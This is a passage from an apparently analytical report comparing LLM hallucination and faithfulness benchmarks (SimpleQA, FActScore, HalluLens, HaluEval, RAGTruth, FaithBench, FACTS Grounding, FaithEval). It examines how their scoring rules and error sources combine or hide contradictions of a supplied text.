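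The table gives the original scores of three models from 2024, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others by subtracting a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |

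The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions attempted. If c is the share of all questions that the model gets right and a is the share it attempts, the F-score simplifies to

F = 2c / (1 + a)

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can reward guessing. Under its formula, one more attempt raises the score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score (F/2). A model with GPT-4o's score would therefore gain from a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. Subtracting a point for each error puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o, because Claude left a third of the questions unanswered and made far fewer errors.

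Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA were wrong or ambiguous. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, reduced the set to 1,000 questions to deal with incorrect labels, repetition and an uneven spread of topics. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on the new set, at 55.6.

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, both on their own and as part of longer queries. The two sets of answers regularly disagreed. A model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it alone, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Even as a measure of knowledge, a SimpleQA score therefore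 applies only to short answers.

### FActScore

Long answers are usually partly right, so a single verdict on the whole answer wastes information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that contain one piece of information each. An annotator or a program then checks whether a chosen knowledge source, C, supports each of them. The score of an answer y is

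f(y) = (atomic facts in y that C supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it doesn't decline to answer.

For example, the search-based system PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023. This sentence contains two facts, that he became an American citizen and that he did so on that date. Wikipedia supports the first but dates the event to November 2020, so the sentence would score 50%.

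In 2023, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three did worse on obscure people and on facts that came late in a biography.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that C doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions hold fairly well for biographies and Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the assumptions and the two steps.

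The score measures precision but not coverage. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that loses no points for failing to explain how she got back into the line of succession. They recommend publishing the score alongside the average number of facts per answer and the share of prompts the model declined to answer.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so they also built automatic checkers. The most successful ones retrieve passages from Wikipedia and prompt a language model to judge whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best checker came within two percentage points of the human score. These close scores can hide mistakes on individual facts, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but a smaller model combined with a second method came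 closer to the human scores for two of the three systems.

### Training data as the standard

*HalluLens* defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data (an extrinsic hallucination) or its input (an intrinsic one). It treats factuality as a separate matter, so a false statement about the world is not always a hallucination.

Its examples concern the Olympics. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and in late 2024 a user asks when the latest Summer Games took place. If the model describes the Tokyo Games of 2021, it is out of date but consistent with its training data, so it hasn't hallucinated. If it answers that the latest Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, that is an extrinsic hallucination. If the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers "Paris" when asked where the document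 places them, that is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris.

TruthfulQA measures factuality, in that it compares a model's answers with facts about the world. A model that says breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is wrong, but it is repeating what people wrote, so its answer agrees with some of its training data.

*HalluLens* adds three tasks for extrinsic hallucination and generates new questions for each evaluation, so that developers can't train on them:

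- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions. A program picks a section of a Wikipedia page, and a language model writes a question that the section answers. In a second step the model extracts the reference answer. Manual checks on a sample found 97.2% of the reference answers correct.
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. Its scoring follows FActScore but adds a measure of recall, so a model can't do well by writing very little.
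- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, such as an animal with the invented name *Penapis lusitanica*. A model fails if its reply treats the thing as real.

PreciseWikiQA reports refusals separately from errors, and a model can do better on one measure but worse on the other. Llama 3.1 405B refused 57% of the questions and was wrong on 27% of those it attempted, while GPT-4o refused only 4% and was wrong on 45% of the rest. Which of these 2024 models was better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

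Hallucination is harder to separate from factuality in scoring than in theory. Developers rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, so *HalluLens* assumes that models were trained on Wikipedia and uses it as a substitute. Its PreciseWikiQA test compares short answers with facts from Wikipedia, much as SimpleQA does for most of its questions, and *HalluLens* reports that the two benchmarks rank models similarly. The distinction still helps with interpreting errors, since a model with old training data needs newer information, while one that invents an Olympic host needs to detect gaps in its knowledge.

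For intrinsic hallucination, *HalluLens* reuses three existing tests. One uses summaries of news articles, another uses questions about accurate documents, and the third, FaithEval, uses questions about documents that are incomplete, inconsistent or false. *HalluLens* does not generate new questions here because a language model might misread a document while judging whether another model had misread it. The paper calls generated tests for this kind of error a promising direction for research, which supports the claim that there was a gap in 2025, but the risk of misjudgment is the main obstacle to filling it.

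### Why a contradicted source leaves no mark on the score

TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and the three new tasks in *HalluLens* all compare an answer with information that isn't in the prompt. Neither the prompt nor the scoring rule includes a source text, so the score can't depend on whether the answer agrees with one.

Adding a document to the prompt wouldn't by itself change this. Suppose the SimpleQA question about the Dutch goalscorer came with a match report, but the grader still compared answers with the reference. If the report correctly named Weghorst, the grader would catch a model that contradicted it by answering "Virgil van Dijk", but only because that answer was also false. If the report mistakenly named van Dijk, the grader would mark a model wrong for repeating the report and right for contradicting it with "Weghorst". The clinic notice with the wrong date posed the same problem.

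Min and colleagues tested PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, so its input included search results. The annotators, however, compared its biographies with Wikipedia. A claim copied faithfully from an inaccurate web page would therefore have counted against it, while one that contradicted its search results but matched Wikipedia would have counted in its favour.

Although the biography test has no source text, FActScore's formula can also measure faithfulness to one, because researchers can choose the knowledge source C. If the prompt asked for a summary of the clinic notice and C were the notice, both "Dr Osei supported the move" and "The York site has twelve nurses" would count as unsupported. The method has no separate label for contradictions.

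In the original experiment, Min and colleagues sorted 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts by hand. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. Another seven were what they call page-level contradictions, which often means that the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true but doesn't. One of these, the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, is closer to an unsupported addition than to a contradiction in this report's terms. The remaining ten included subjective statements and mistakes by the annotators. The sample is small, but the "not supported" label evidently covers very different errors.

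A "faithfulness" score also doesn't always measure agreement with a source text. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 0.927 for GPT-4o on FActScore's biography prompts, which supply no source document. The score means that the claims in GPT-4o's biographies rarely contradicted its own answers to separate short questions.

### A question is also an input

These benchmarks penalize some misreadings of the input, because the question is part of the input and a model that misreads it will usually lose the point. One SimpleQA item asks for the day, month and year in which the Carrie Underwood album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. If a model misread "certified" as "released" and gave the release date, the grader would mark it wrong. But the grader would give the same mark to a model that understood the question and didn't know the date, so readers can't tell from the score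 how many errors came from misreading.

Sometimes the question alone is enough to refute the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and reliably counted correctly. The paper classes DeepSeek-V3's error as an intrinsic hallucination, one that contradicts the prompt, but the communications paper in the previous section classed a very similar mistake, a wrong count of the letter "t", as a fact-conflicting error.

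*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models overlook conditions in questions. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the user needs the car there. Each of the 500 everyday questions has a tempting option that would defeat the user's purpose and a less obvious one that wouldn't. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 without its reasoning mode.

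These are input-conflicting errors in the broad sense, since the answer fails to meet a need that the request makes clear. Few are contradictions in the narrow sense. The answer "Walk there", for example, doesn't deny anything the user wrote. Hu and colleagues designed the questions as traps, so the percentages don't estimate how often models misread ordinary requests.

The second half of Hu and colleagues' test shows how much difference a source text can make. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. With only the two names to choose from, the models picked the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Gaps in knowledge don't fully explain these errors, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting was asked about the relevant facts separately, it got both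 right in 61% of the cases it had previously got wrong.

When the prompt also included profiles of the two scientists, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no mistakes. This is evidence that current models do not often contradict what they read, at least when the text is a short profile and the task is to choose between two names. Results might be quite different for a long contract or a free-form summary. Gemini's low error rates should also be treated with caution because Gemini helped write the questions about scientists.

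A benchmark without documents can measure some conflicts with the input if its designers write the questions for that purpose. The TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FActScore papers state other purposes. In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues define truth as literal truth about the real world, and in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues limit their claims to short factual questions. None of the three papers claims to measure contradictions of a source text, so it would be unfair to fault the tests for missing them.

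### Why there is no general hallucination rate

Scores on these benchmarks are misleading when treated as a model's overall tendency to hallucinate. The table shows how widely one model's "hallucination rate" can vary. All the figures are for GPT-4o in 2024, though the exact version may differ between tests.

| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 60.8% |
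| PreciseWikiQA | Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 45.2% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Replies that treated an invented thing as real | 42.3% |
| LongWiki | Claims that Wikipedia didn't support | 29.0% |
| Vectara's leaderboard for summaries | Summaries inconsistent with the article | 1.5% |

The figures differ partly because they use different units, and partly because SimpleQA's questions are hard by design. Only the last test gives the model a source text, and a reader could not predict its result from the SimpleQA score alone, or the reverse. The 60.8% would tell a company little about how well a model summarises news articles, and the 1.5% would be of little use to one that wants to answer obscure factual questions without a search engine.

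A developer can avoid this problem by reporting both kinds of test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, lists SimpleQA Verified, which it describes as a test of recall without tools or context, and FACTS Grounding, which tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. It puts both under the heading "Factuality", so readers have to check the descriptions to learn that only FACTS Grounding tests agreement with supplied text. At least one developer in 2026 therefore doesn't rely on tests of world knowledge alone. Settling the premise about the best-known benchmarks for the whole industry would require comparing this report with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report for their current models.

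Hallucination tests of either kind may also have less influence than general tests of ability. Kalai and colleagues quote a statement from the 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". They argue that the tests developers care about most contribute to hallucination.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Some errors begin in pre-training. A person's birthday follows no pattern that would let a model work it out, so a model that has seen it only once is likely to get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model straight out of pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

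Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the scoring on most tests discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

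Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer now loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of one point, which is the rule used in the last column of the SimpleQA table. The models in that table weren't told about any penalty and might have declined more questions if they had been.

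Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks because they expect extra hallucination tests to have little effect while the other benchmarks reward guessing. Their criticism applies less directly to the tests in this section, because TruthfulQA accepts "No comment", SimpleQA records unattempted questions separately, and FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. But SimpleQA's F-score still favours guessing in many cases, which a confidence target would fix.

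The rule changes the penalty for a wrong answer but not how correctness is judged, so it wouldn't reveal contradictions of a source text. If SimpleQA adopted it, the grader would still compare each answer with a reference, and the model would still have no document to contradict.

Even if a test did supply the clinic notice, the penalty would work better against some errors than others. A model asked how many nurses work at the York site could detect that the notice doesn't include the number, and the nine-point penalty would favour acknowledging this over guessing. A model that had misread the notice and had high confidence that Dr Osei supported the move would answer anyway. It would lose nine points, the same as for a wrong birthday, so readers couldn't tell from the total score which mistake it had made.

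## Benchmarks that compare answers with a supplied text

The strongest objection to the argument is that faithfulness benchmarks already exist. They supply a source text and should count any output that contradicts it as an error. If they work, researchers can already measure the contradictions of the input that TruthfulQA and SimpleQA leave out. The strength of the objection depends on where each benchmark gets its errors and what its score combines.

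### HaluEval

Most of the errors in *HaluEval*, a dataset for testing checkers, were made by prompting a language model to write them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 news articles with correct summaries and had ChatGPT write a hallucinated summary of each. The prompt asked for a summary that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect" and described three ways to write one: adding true information that isn't in the article, adding false information, or contradicting the article.

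ChatGPT wrote two hallucinated summaries of each article, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it in parts over a conversation. It then chose the more plausible one. The instruction limited the hallucinated summary to about five words more than the correct one, so a checker can't easily spot it by its length.

To test a checker, the researchers show it the article with either the correct or the hallucinated summary, picked at random, and ask whether the summary contains hallucinated information. The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct. Guessing would score about 50%, and the best model in 2023, ChatGPT, scored 58.53%.

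The instruction contradicts itself by first asking for something factually incorrect and then, in the pattern for unsupported additions, asking for a summary "which is factual". The example of this pattern uses a news item about an injured chameleon that a dog walker found at Marl Park. The hallucinated summary places the park in Cardiff and states as fact that the owners abandoned the animal, though an inspector had said only that this was possible. The "right" summary also places the find in Cardiff Bay, although the item never mentions Cardiff. A strict checker would flag both summaries and be marked wrong for flagging the "right" one.

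The dialogue part has 10,000 conversations, each with a few lines of background knowledge. ChatGPT took a correct reply and replaced a name in it. In one example, the background states that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, and the altered reply credits Steven Spielberg. The reply contradicts the background, but the standard prompt for checkers includes only the conversation, the reply and an instruction to rely on world knowledge. A checker can catch the error only if it already knows who directed the film, much as in SimpleQA. In a separate run, Li, Cheng and colleagues supplied facts retrieved from Wikipedia, which raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 72.40% to 73.80%.

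### RAGTruth

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from those that occur naturally. They gave six models ordinary tasks and had people mark the errors in whatever the models wrote. There were three tasks:

- Answer an everyday question from three retrieved passages. The prompt told the model to keep strictly to the passages and gave it a sentence to use if they didn't contain the answer.
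- Write an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and up to three customer reviews, all taken from the review site Yelp.
- Summarise a news article.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023. Each answered 2,965 prompts, which gave 17,790 responses. Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third reviewed it if the first two differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of marked spans (stretches of text). Each span received one of four labels, illustrated here with shortened examples from the paper.

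| Label | In the source text | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record lists reservations as "false". | The restaurant takes reservations. |
| Subtle conflict | It is hard to get a table because the place is always crowded. | The restaurant is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout. | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery. |
| Subtle baseless information | Stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

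An evident conflict, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name, is easy to verify, while a subtle one shifts the meaning and takes more understanding to notice. The boundary isn't always clear. For example, a customer review praised a bar's "amazing happy hour", and a model wrote that the happy hour ran daily from 4 to 7 pm. The paper classifies this as subtle, though many readers would call invented hours evident.

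The annotators also marked details that were missing from the source but might well be true, such as the name of a local officer. These details carry an extra tag and make up 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans (13.5%). Researchers who want a more lenient standard can leave them out.

Another tag covers empty fields. In the Yelp records, "null" means that the value is unknown, but models often read it as "no". The annotators marked such statements as evident baseless information. These statements account for 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's business overviews and only 69 of the 384 in GPT-3.5's. How the two models compare on this task therefore depends largely on whether these spans count as errors. The totals are similar with them included, but without them GPT-4 has 145 errors and GPT-3.5 has 315.

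At least one hallucination appeared in 43.1% of all responses. The rate was 68.6% for business overviews and around 30% for the other tasks. Across models, it ranged from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral 7B. Writing business overviews is the task most like the clinic booking agent's work, because the model has to put a structured record into words. Claiming that a restaurant takes reservations when its record shows that it doesn't is the same kind of error as offering an appointment on a day with no free slots. However, an agent also has to decide which record to look up.

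RAGTruth also ranks checkers on whole responses and on spans. The span score compares the characters a checker flags with those the annotators marked. If annotators marked "supported" in "Dr Osei supported the move" and a checker flagged "supported the move", the checker found all 9 marked characters but flagged 18, so its recall is 1.0 and its precision is 0.5.

Researchers were still using RAGTruth in 2026. Yamada and Arase score their checker by characters, while *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores whole answers. That paper also uses parts of RAGBench, a collection of about 100,000 examples that includes questions about car manuals. Four open Llama and Mistral models from 2023 produced 93% of RAGTruth's marked spans, so a good score in 2026 mostly reflects success at detecting those models' errors.

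### Vectara's leaderboard and FaithBench

Vectara, a company that develops retrieval-augmented generation, runs a public leaderboard on which dozens of models summarise the same passages. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, classifies each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its passage. The 1.5% for GPT-4o in the previous section came from this leaderboard. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the passages came from six older summarisation and fact-checking datasets, with about a quarter from FEVER.

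Some of the passages can easily mislead a model. One joins a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, to a sentence about James Taylor's album of the same name. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on Taylor's album, which the passage doesn't state. The passage would also be an odd document for a real user to supply.

Bao and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, built FaithBench by having people label a small part of this material. They ran five checkers over summaries by ten models and kept passages where the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, because they thought human effort would be wasted on obvious hallucinations that machines already find. After they removed badly formed passages, FaithBench had 66 passages and 660 summaries.

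Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked spans and labelled them:

- A *questionable* span is one that people might reasonably disagree about, such as "almost 3 hours" for a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes.
- A *benign* span goes beyond the passage, but common sense or general knowledge supports it. For example, the passage mentions "President Biden" and the summary calls him Joe Biden.
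- An *unwanted* span is a clear hallucination that isn't benign. It is intrinsic if the passage contradicts it. It is extrinsic if the passage doesn't support it, nobody could infer it, and it isn't factual.

FaithBench's definitions are thus more lenient than RAGTruth's about true additions, but its annotators did not always apply them leniently. In one example, a passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020, and a summary adds that they were cases of a "disease". The annotators labelled this addition unwanted and extrinsic, although it is widely known that these were Covid-19 cases. Agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance when they worked alone, but improved considerably after they discussed their differences.

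A summary's overall label is the worst label on any of its spans. The table gives the percentage of summaries from four of the ten models that count as hallucinated under each of three definitions.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.34 | 52.46 | 65.57 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.26 | 54.10 | 62.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.18 | 62.30 | 83.61 |
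| Mistral-7B | 68.85 | 78.69 | 85.25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten when only unwanted hallucinations were counted, but fell to joint seventh when benign ones were also counted. It often added things that a reader might accept or even welcome. A company that needs summaries to add nothing to the source text would rank it lower than one that only wants to avoid false statements.

GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 39% on FaithBench and 1.5% on the leaderboard, although both draw on the same pool of material. FaithBench kept only the difficult cases, which raises its rate. The leaderboard uses an automatic checker, and any error the checker misses lowers the leaderboard's rate. The two figures alone don't show how much of the gap each effect explains. Both tests rank the models in roughly the same order, which is some reason to trust the leaderboard's comparisons even if its percentages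 are too low.

The choice of checker can matter a great deal for such a leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that one judging method's balanced accuracy on FaithBench ranged from 60.8% to 84.0%, depending on which language model did the judging.

FaithBench's passages are also short, with the middle half between 106 and 380 words. Some models hallucinated more on shorter passages, and Bao and colleagues found that models had often added information in a sample of those errors. A model has little to misread in a short text but plenty of room to elaborate. In RAGTruth's news summaries, however, the average number of hallucinations per response rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. Neither result is much help in predicting how often models hallucinate when the source is as long as a two-hundred-page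 contract.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by researchers at Google and Kaggle, uses much longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens. Each prompt combines a document with a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary or a rewrite. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, the benchmark has 1,719 prompts on subjects that include medicine, law and finance. The organisers published 860 and kept 859 private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

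The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that needed creativity, mathematics, expert knowledge or an interpretation of the author's intent. A model that gives a wrong answer has therefore most likely misread the document or added to it.

LLM judges score responses in two phases. They first disqualify any response that doesn't fulfil the user's request, because a model could otherwise score well by repeating one safe sentence from the document. They then count each remaining response as accurate only if the document fully supports it. The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the final score combined their verdicts. Using models from three companies should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

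Because a single unsupported claim fails the whole response, long answers are at a disadvantage. Suppose that a response makes *n* claims and that each has the same independent chance *q* of being supported. The chance that the response passes is

P(pass) = qⁿ

If 99% of a model's claims are supported and a response passes only when all its claims are, a response with 20 claims passes about 82% of the time and one with 40 claims about 67% of the time. A model with a pass rate in the low eighties could therefore be getting nearly every claim right. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that errors are independent, and real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages.

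The review lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as an early leader, with a score of 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version in December 2025 with the same prompts but updated judges. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because a stricter judge would give the same answers a lower score.

The final score covers everything that Zhang and colleagues' survey calls an input-conflicting hallucination. A four-sentence reply to a request for one sentence could fail in the first phase. The answer that says "Dr Osei supported the move" and the one with the twelve nurses would both fail in the second. There is a good case for treating the last two alike because, as *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out, missing support is already a failure when an answer has to rest on a supplied document. But someone who knows only that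 a model failed 16% of the prompts can't tell whether it misreads documents, embellishes them or ignores requests.

### FaithEval

FaithEval deliberately supplies defective documents. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that runs more than 40 safety and security tests on language models, includes it as a set of 4,992 questions, each with a supplied context. The contexts are of three kinds, shown here with invented versions of the clinic notice.

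| Context | What the notice says | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | It gives no opening time. | When does the York site open? | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | One paragraph gives 8 and another gives 9. | When does the York site open? | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | It places York in Scotland. | Which country is York in? | Scotland |

The score is accuracy, the share of questions that get the expected answer. Scoring doesn't require judging whether a long response is faithful, so it avoids much of the uncertainty of LLM judges.

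The type of error depends on whether the context lacks the answer, contradicts itself, or states something false. If the notice gives no opening time and the model answers "8", it has made an unsupported addition. If the notice gives both 8 and 9, the answer "8" agrees with one paragraph and contradicts the other, and the model's mistake is not reporting the conflict. If the notice places York in Scotland and the model answers "England", it has contradicted the source text with a true statement, as the models in *Harmful Factuality* did when they restored original names.

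Accuracy on the counterfactual questions is therefore the closest any of these benchmarks comes to a separate score for contradictions. But these questions only test whether a model follows the text when the text conflicts with its prior knowledge. A model could do very well on them and still mix up Dr Osei and Dr Patel. It has no prior knowledge of either doctor, so that error must have another cause, such as losing track of who did what.

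### Three sources of errors

The benchmarks obtain their errors in different ways, which affects how many contradictions they contain. HaluEval's summaries contain errors that a model was instructed to write. RAGTruth simulates real use by collecting model outputs to prepared queries. AuthenHallu samples natural errors from conversations that people started for their own purposes.

When a model is prompted to produce errors, the mix of error types depends on the prompt and on how the model follows it. HaluEval has 3,824 summaries written to contradict the article, 3,562 with false information and 2,614 that are factual but not supported by the article. Contradictions therefore make up 38% of its hallucinated summaries, but this figure doesn't measure how often models contradict articles without being asked to. In the dialogue part, 8,330 of the 10,000 altered replies replace a name with a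 very similar one.

The wording of the instruction also affects which kinds of contradiction appear. Suppose ChatGPT was given the clinic notice and a correct summary, and told to write something that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The easiest way is to change one fact, such as replacing York with Hull. Dropping a qualification such as "except on Sundays" fits the instruction less well, because the sentence might still be arguably true. Contradicting a mistaken notice by giving the true date doesn't fit it at all, because the result wouldn't be factually incorrect.

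A model prompted to produce an error is also given a correct answer to alter, whereas a model that misreads a document usually has none. HaluEval then keeps the more plausible of two attempts, so implausible errors are probably rarer in it than in ordinary use.

As with the errors inserted for *HAD*, the samples may also not match their intended patterns. ChatGPT both wrote and selected them, and Li, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the samples still need quality control. HaluEval's figures are inconsistent too. A breakdown of the summaries that ChatGPT failed to recognise attributes 3,106 failures to the pattern for factual but unsupported summaries, but the dataset has only 2,614 summaries of that kind. HaluEval's results by pattern are therefore weak evidence about which errors are hard to find.

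Models given prepared queries make their own mistakes, but researchers still choose the tasks. In RAGTruth, business overviews make up 35% of the responses but contain 65% of the marked spans. Baseless information outnumbers conflict in the benchmark overall, but this mix reflects the task based on restaurant records more than the news or question tasks.

How a benchmark selects its cases can also change the mix. FaithBench left out most of the cases on which checkers agreed, including any blatant contradictions that all of them caught. HaluEval also has a smaller part, with 5,000 hand-labelled ChatGPT answers to general requests. The researchers sampled three answers to each of 52,000 requests and kept the requests whose answers were least alike, because they expected more hallucinations there. Annotators found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 answers (19.5%), and the rate for all 52,000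 requests would presumably be lower.

Real conversations avoid both problems because nobody wrote the queries or the errors for a test. But researchers can only sample what users happened to type, which in AuthenHallu rarely included a document. Conversations about contracts or medical letters would be more useful here, though people are least likely to let researchers publish those.

Prepared queries with realistic documents are probably the best available compromise for estimating how often models contradict documents. Induced errors are instead suited to testing whether a checker can find a particular kind of error that researchers know is there.

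### Which benchmarks report contradictions separately

Most of the benchmarks that distinguish contradictions in their labels still combine them with other errors in their main scores.

| Benchmark | What determines whether an output is wrong | Separate result for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, summaries | The instruction that ChatGPT followed | Counts by pattern, but a single accuracy score |
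| HaluEval, dialogue | The instruction that ChatGPT followed | None; the patterns describe the replacement name |
| RAGTruth | Human annotators | Frequency and recall by type; precision and F1 for all types together |
| FaithBench | Human annotators | Labels on spans; rankings combine intrinsic and extrinsic |
| FaithEval | A fixed expected answer | Approximate, from the counterfactual questions |
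| FACTS Grounding | Several LLM judges | None |
| Vectara's leaderboard | The HHEM checker | None |

RAGTruth can report recall by type because each error the annotators marked has a type label, so we can count how many of the conflicts a checker found. Precision by type would require the checker to label its own flags, and the standard prompt doesn't include that instruction. When a checker wrongly flags a correct sentence, there is therefore no way to tell whether the mistake should count against its precision on conflicts or on baseless information.

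The aiXamine platform averages the results of its hallucination tests into one score. The tests include SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, FaithEval, HaluEval and a test based on Wikipedia biographies. A model that recalls obscure facts but ignores the documents it receives could therefore get the same score as a model that follows the documents but recalls few obscure facts.

The mixture also shows that by 2025 at least one general test suite did not rely only on questions about the world. The premise that the best-known benchmarks cannot detect contradictions is true of TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FActScore's biographies, which supply no source text, but not of benchmarks that supply one and show it to the scorer. On RAGTruth, FaithBench, FACTS Grounding or Vectara's leaderboard, a model that wrote "Dr Osei supported the move" would lose credit if the annotator or checker noticed the error. HaluEval's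 dialogue test is the exception, because its standard prompt leaves out the text that the reply contradicts.

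## What a single faithfulness score hides

Most benchmarks with a source text publish one overall score, which can hide the contradictions they detect. That score may combine contradictions with additions, rise when a model refuses or says very little, or depend only on the final answer.

### Contradictions and additions in one total

Yamada and Arase counted the characters that annotators had marked as each type of error in RAGTruth's output from 2023 models. They covered two of the three tasks, leaving out the business overviews because their source records aren't ordinary text. The totals seem to come from the 1,800 test responses.

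| Hallucinated characters | Question answering | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 2,349 | 5,812 |
| Subtle conflict | 0 | 339 |
| Evident baseless information | 23,441 | 10,820 |
| Subtle baseless information | 5,545 | 1,020 |
| Total | 31,335 | 17,991 |
| Conflict as a share of the total | 7.5% | 34.2% |

These shares are measured in characters, not errors. An invented sentence can run to a hundred characters, while a conflict may be a single wrong number, so conflicts could make up a larger share of errors than of characters. But the annotators sometimes marked far more than the wrong word. In one case, the source passage says that the ADA, a US disability law, applies to private employers with "four to fifteen" employees. The answer gives that range for a different law and says the ADA starts at twenty employees. The annotators marked the whole comparison, which is nearly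 200 characters long.

The mix of error types matters when researchers rank checkers. A checker that found all the baseless information and none of the contradictions would have a recall of 92.5% on question answering and 66% on news summaries. The question-answering score would barely reflect its failure to find any contradictions.

Rankings of models have the same weakness. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions about documents, with at most one error per answer. Model A makes 40 unsupported additions and 2 contradictions. Model B makes 10 unsupported additions and 12 contradictions. B ranks higher because its error rate is 2.2% and A's is 4.2%, but B contradicts the documents six times as often.

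Which model is actually better depends on how much worse a contradiction is than an addition. If a contradiction does *w* times as much harm, the total harm is

A: 40 + 2*w*

B: 10 + 12*w*

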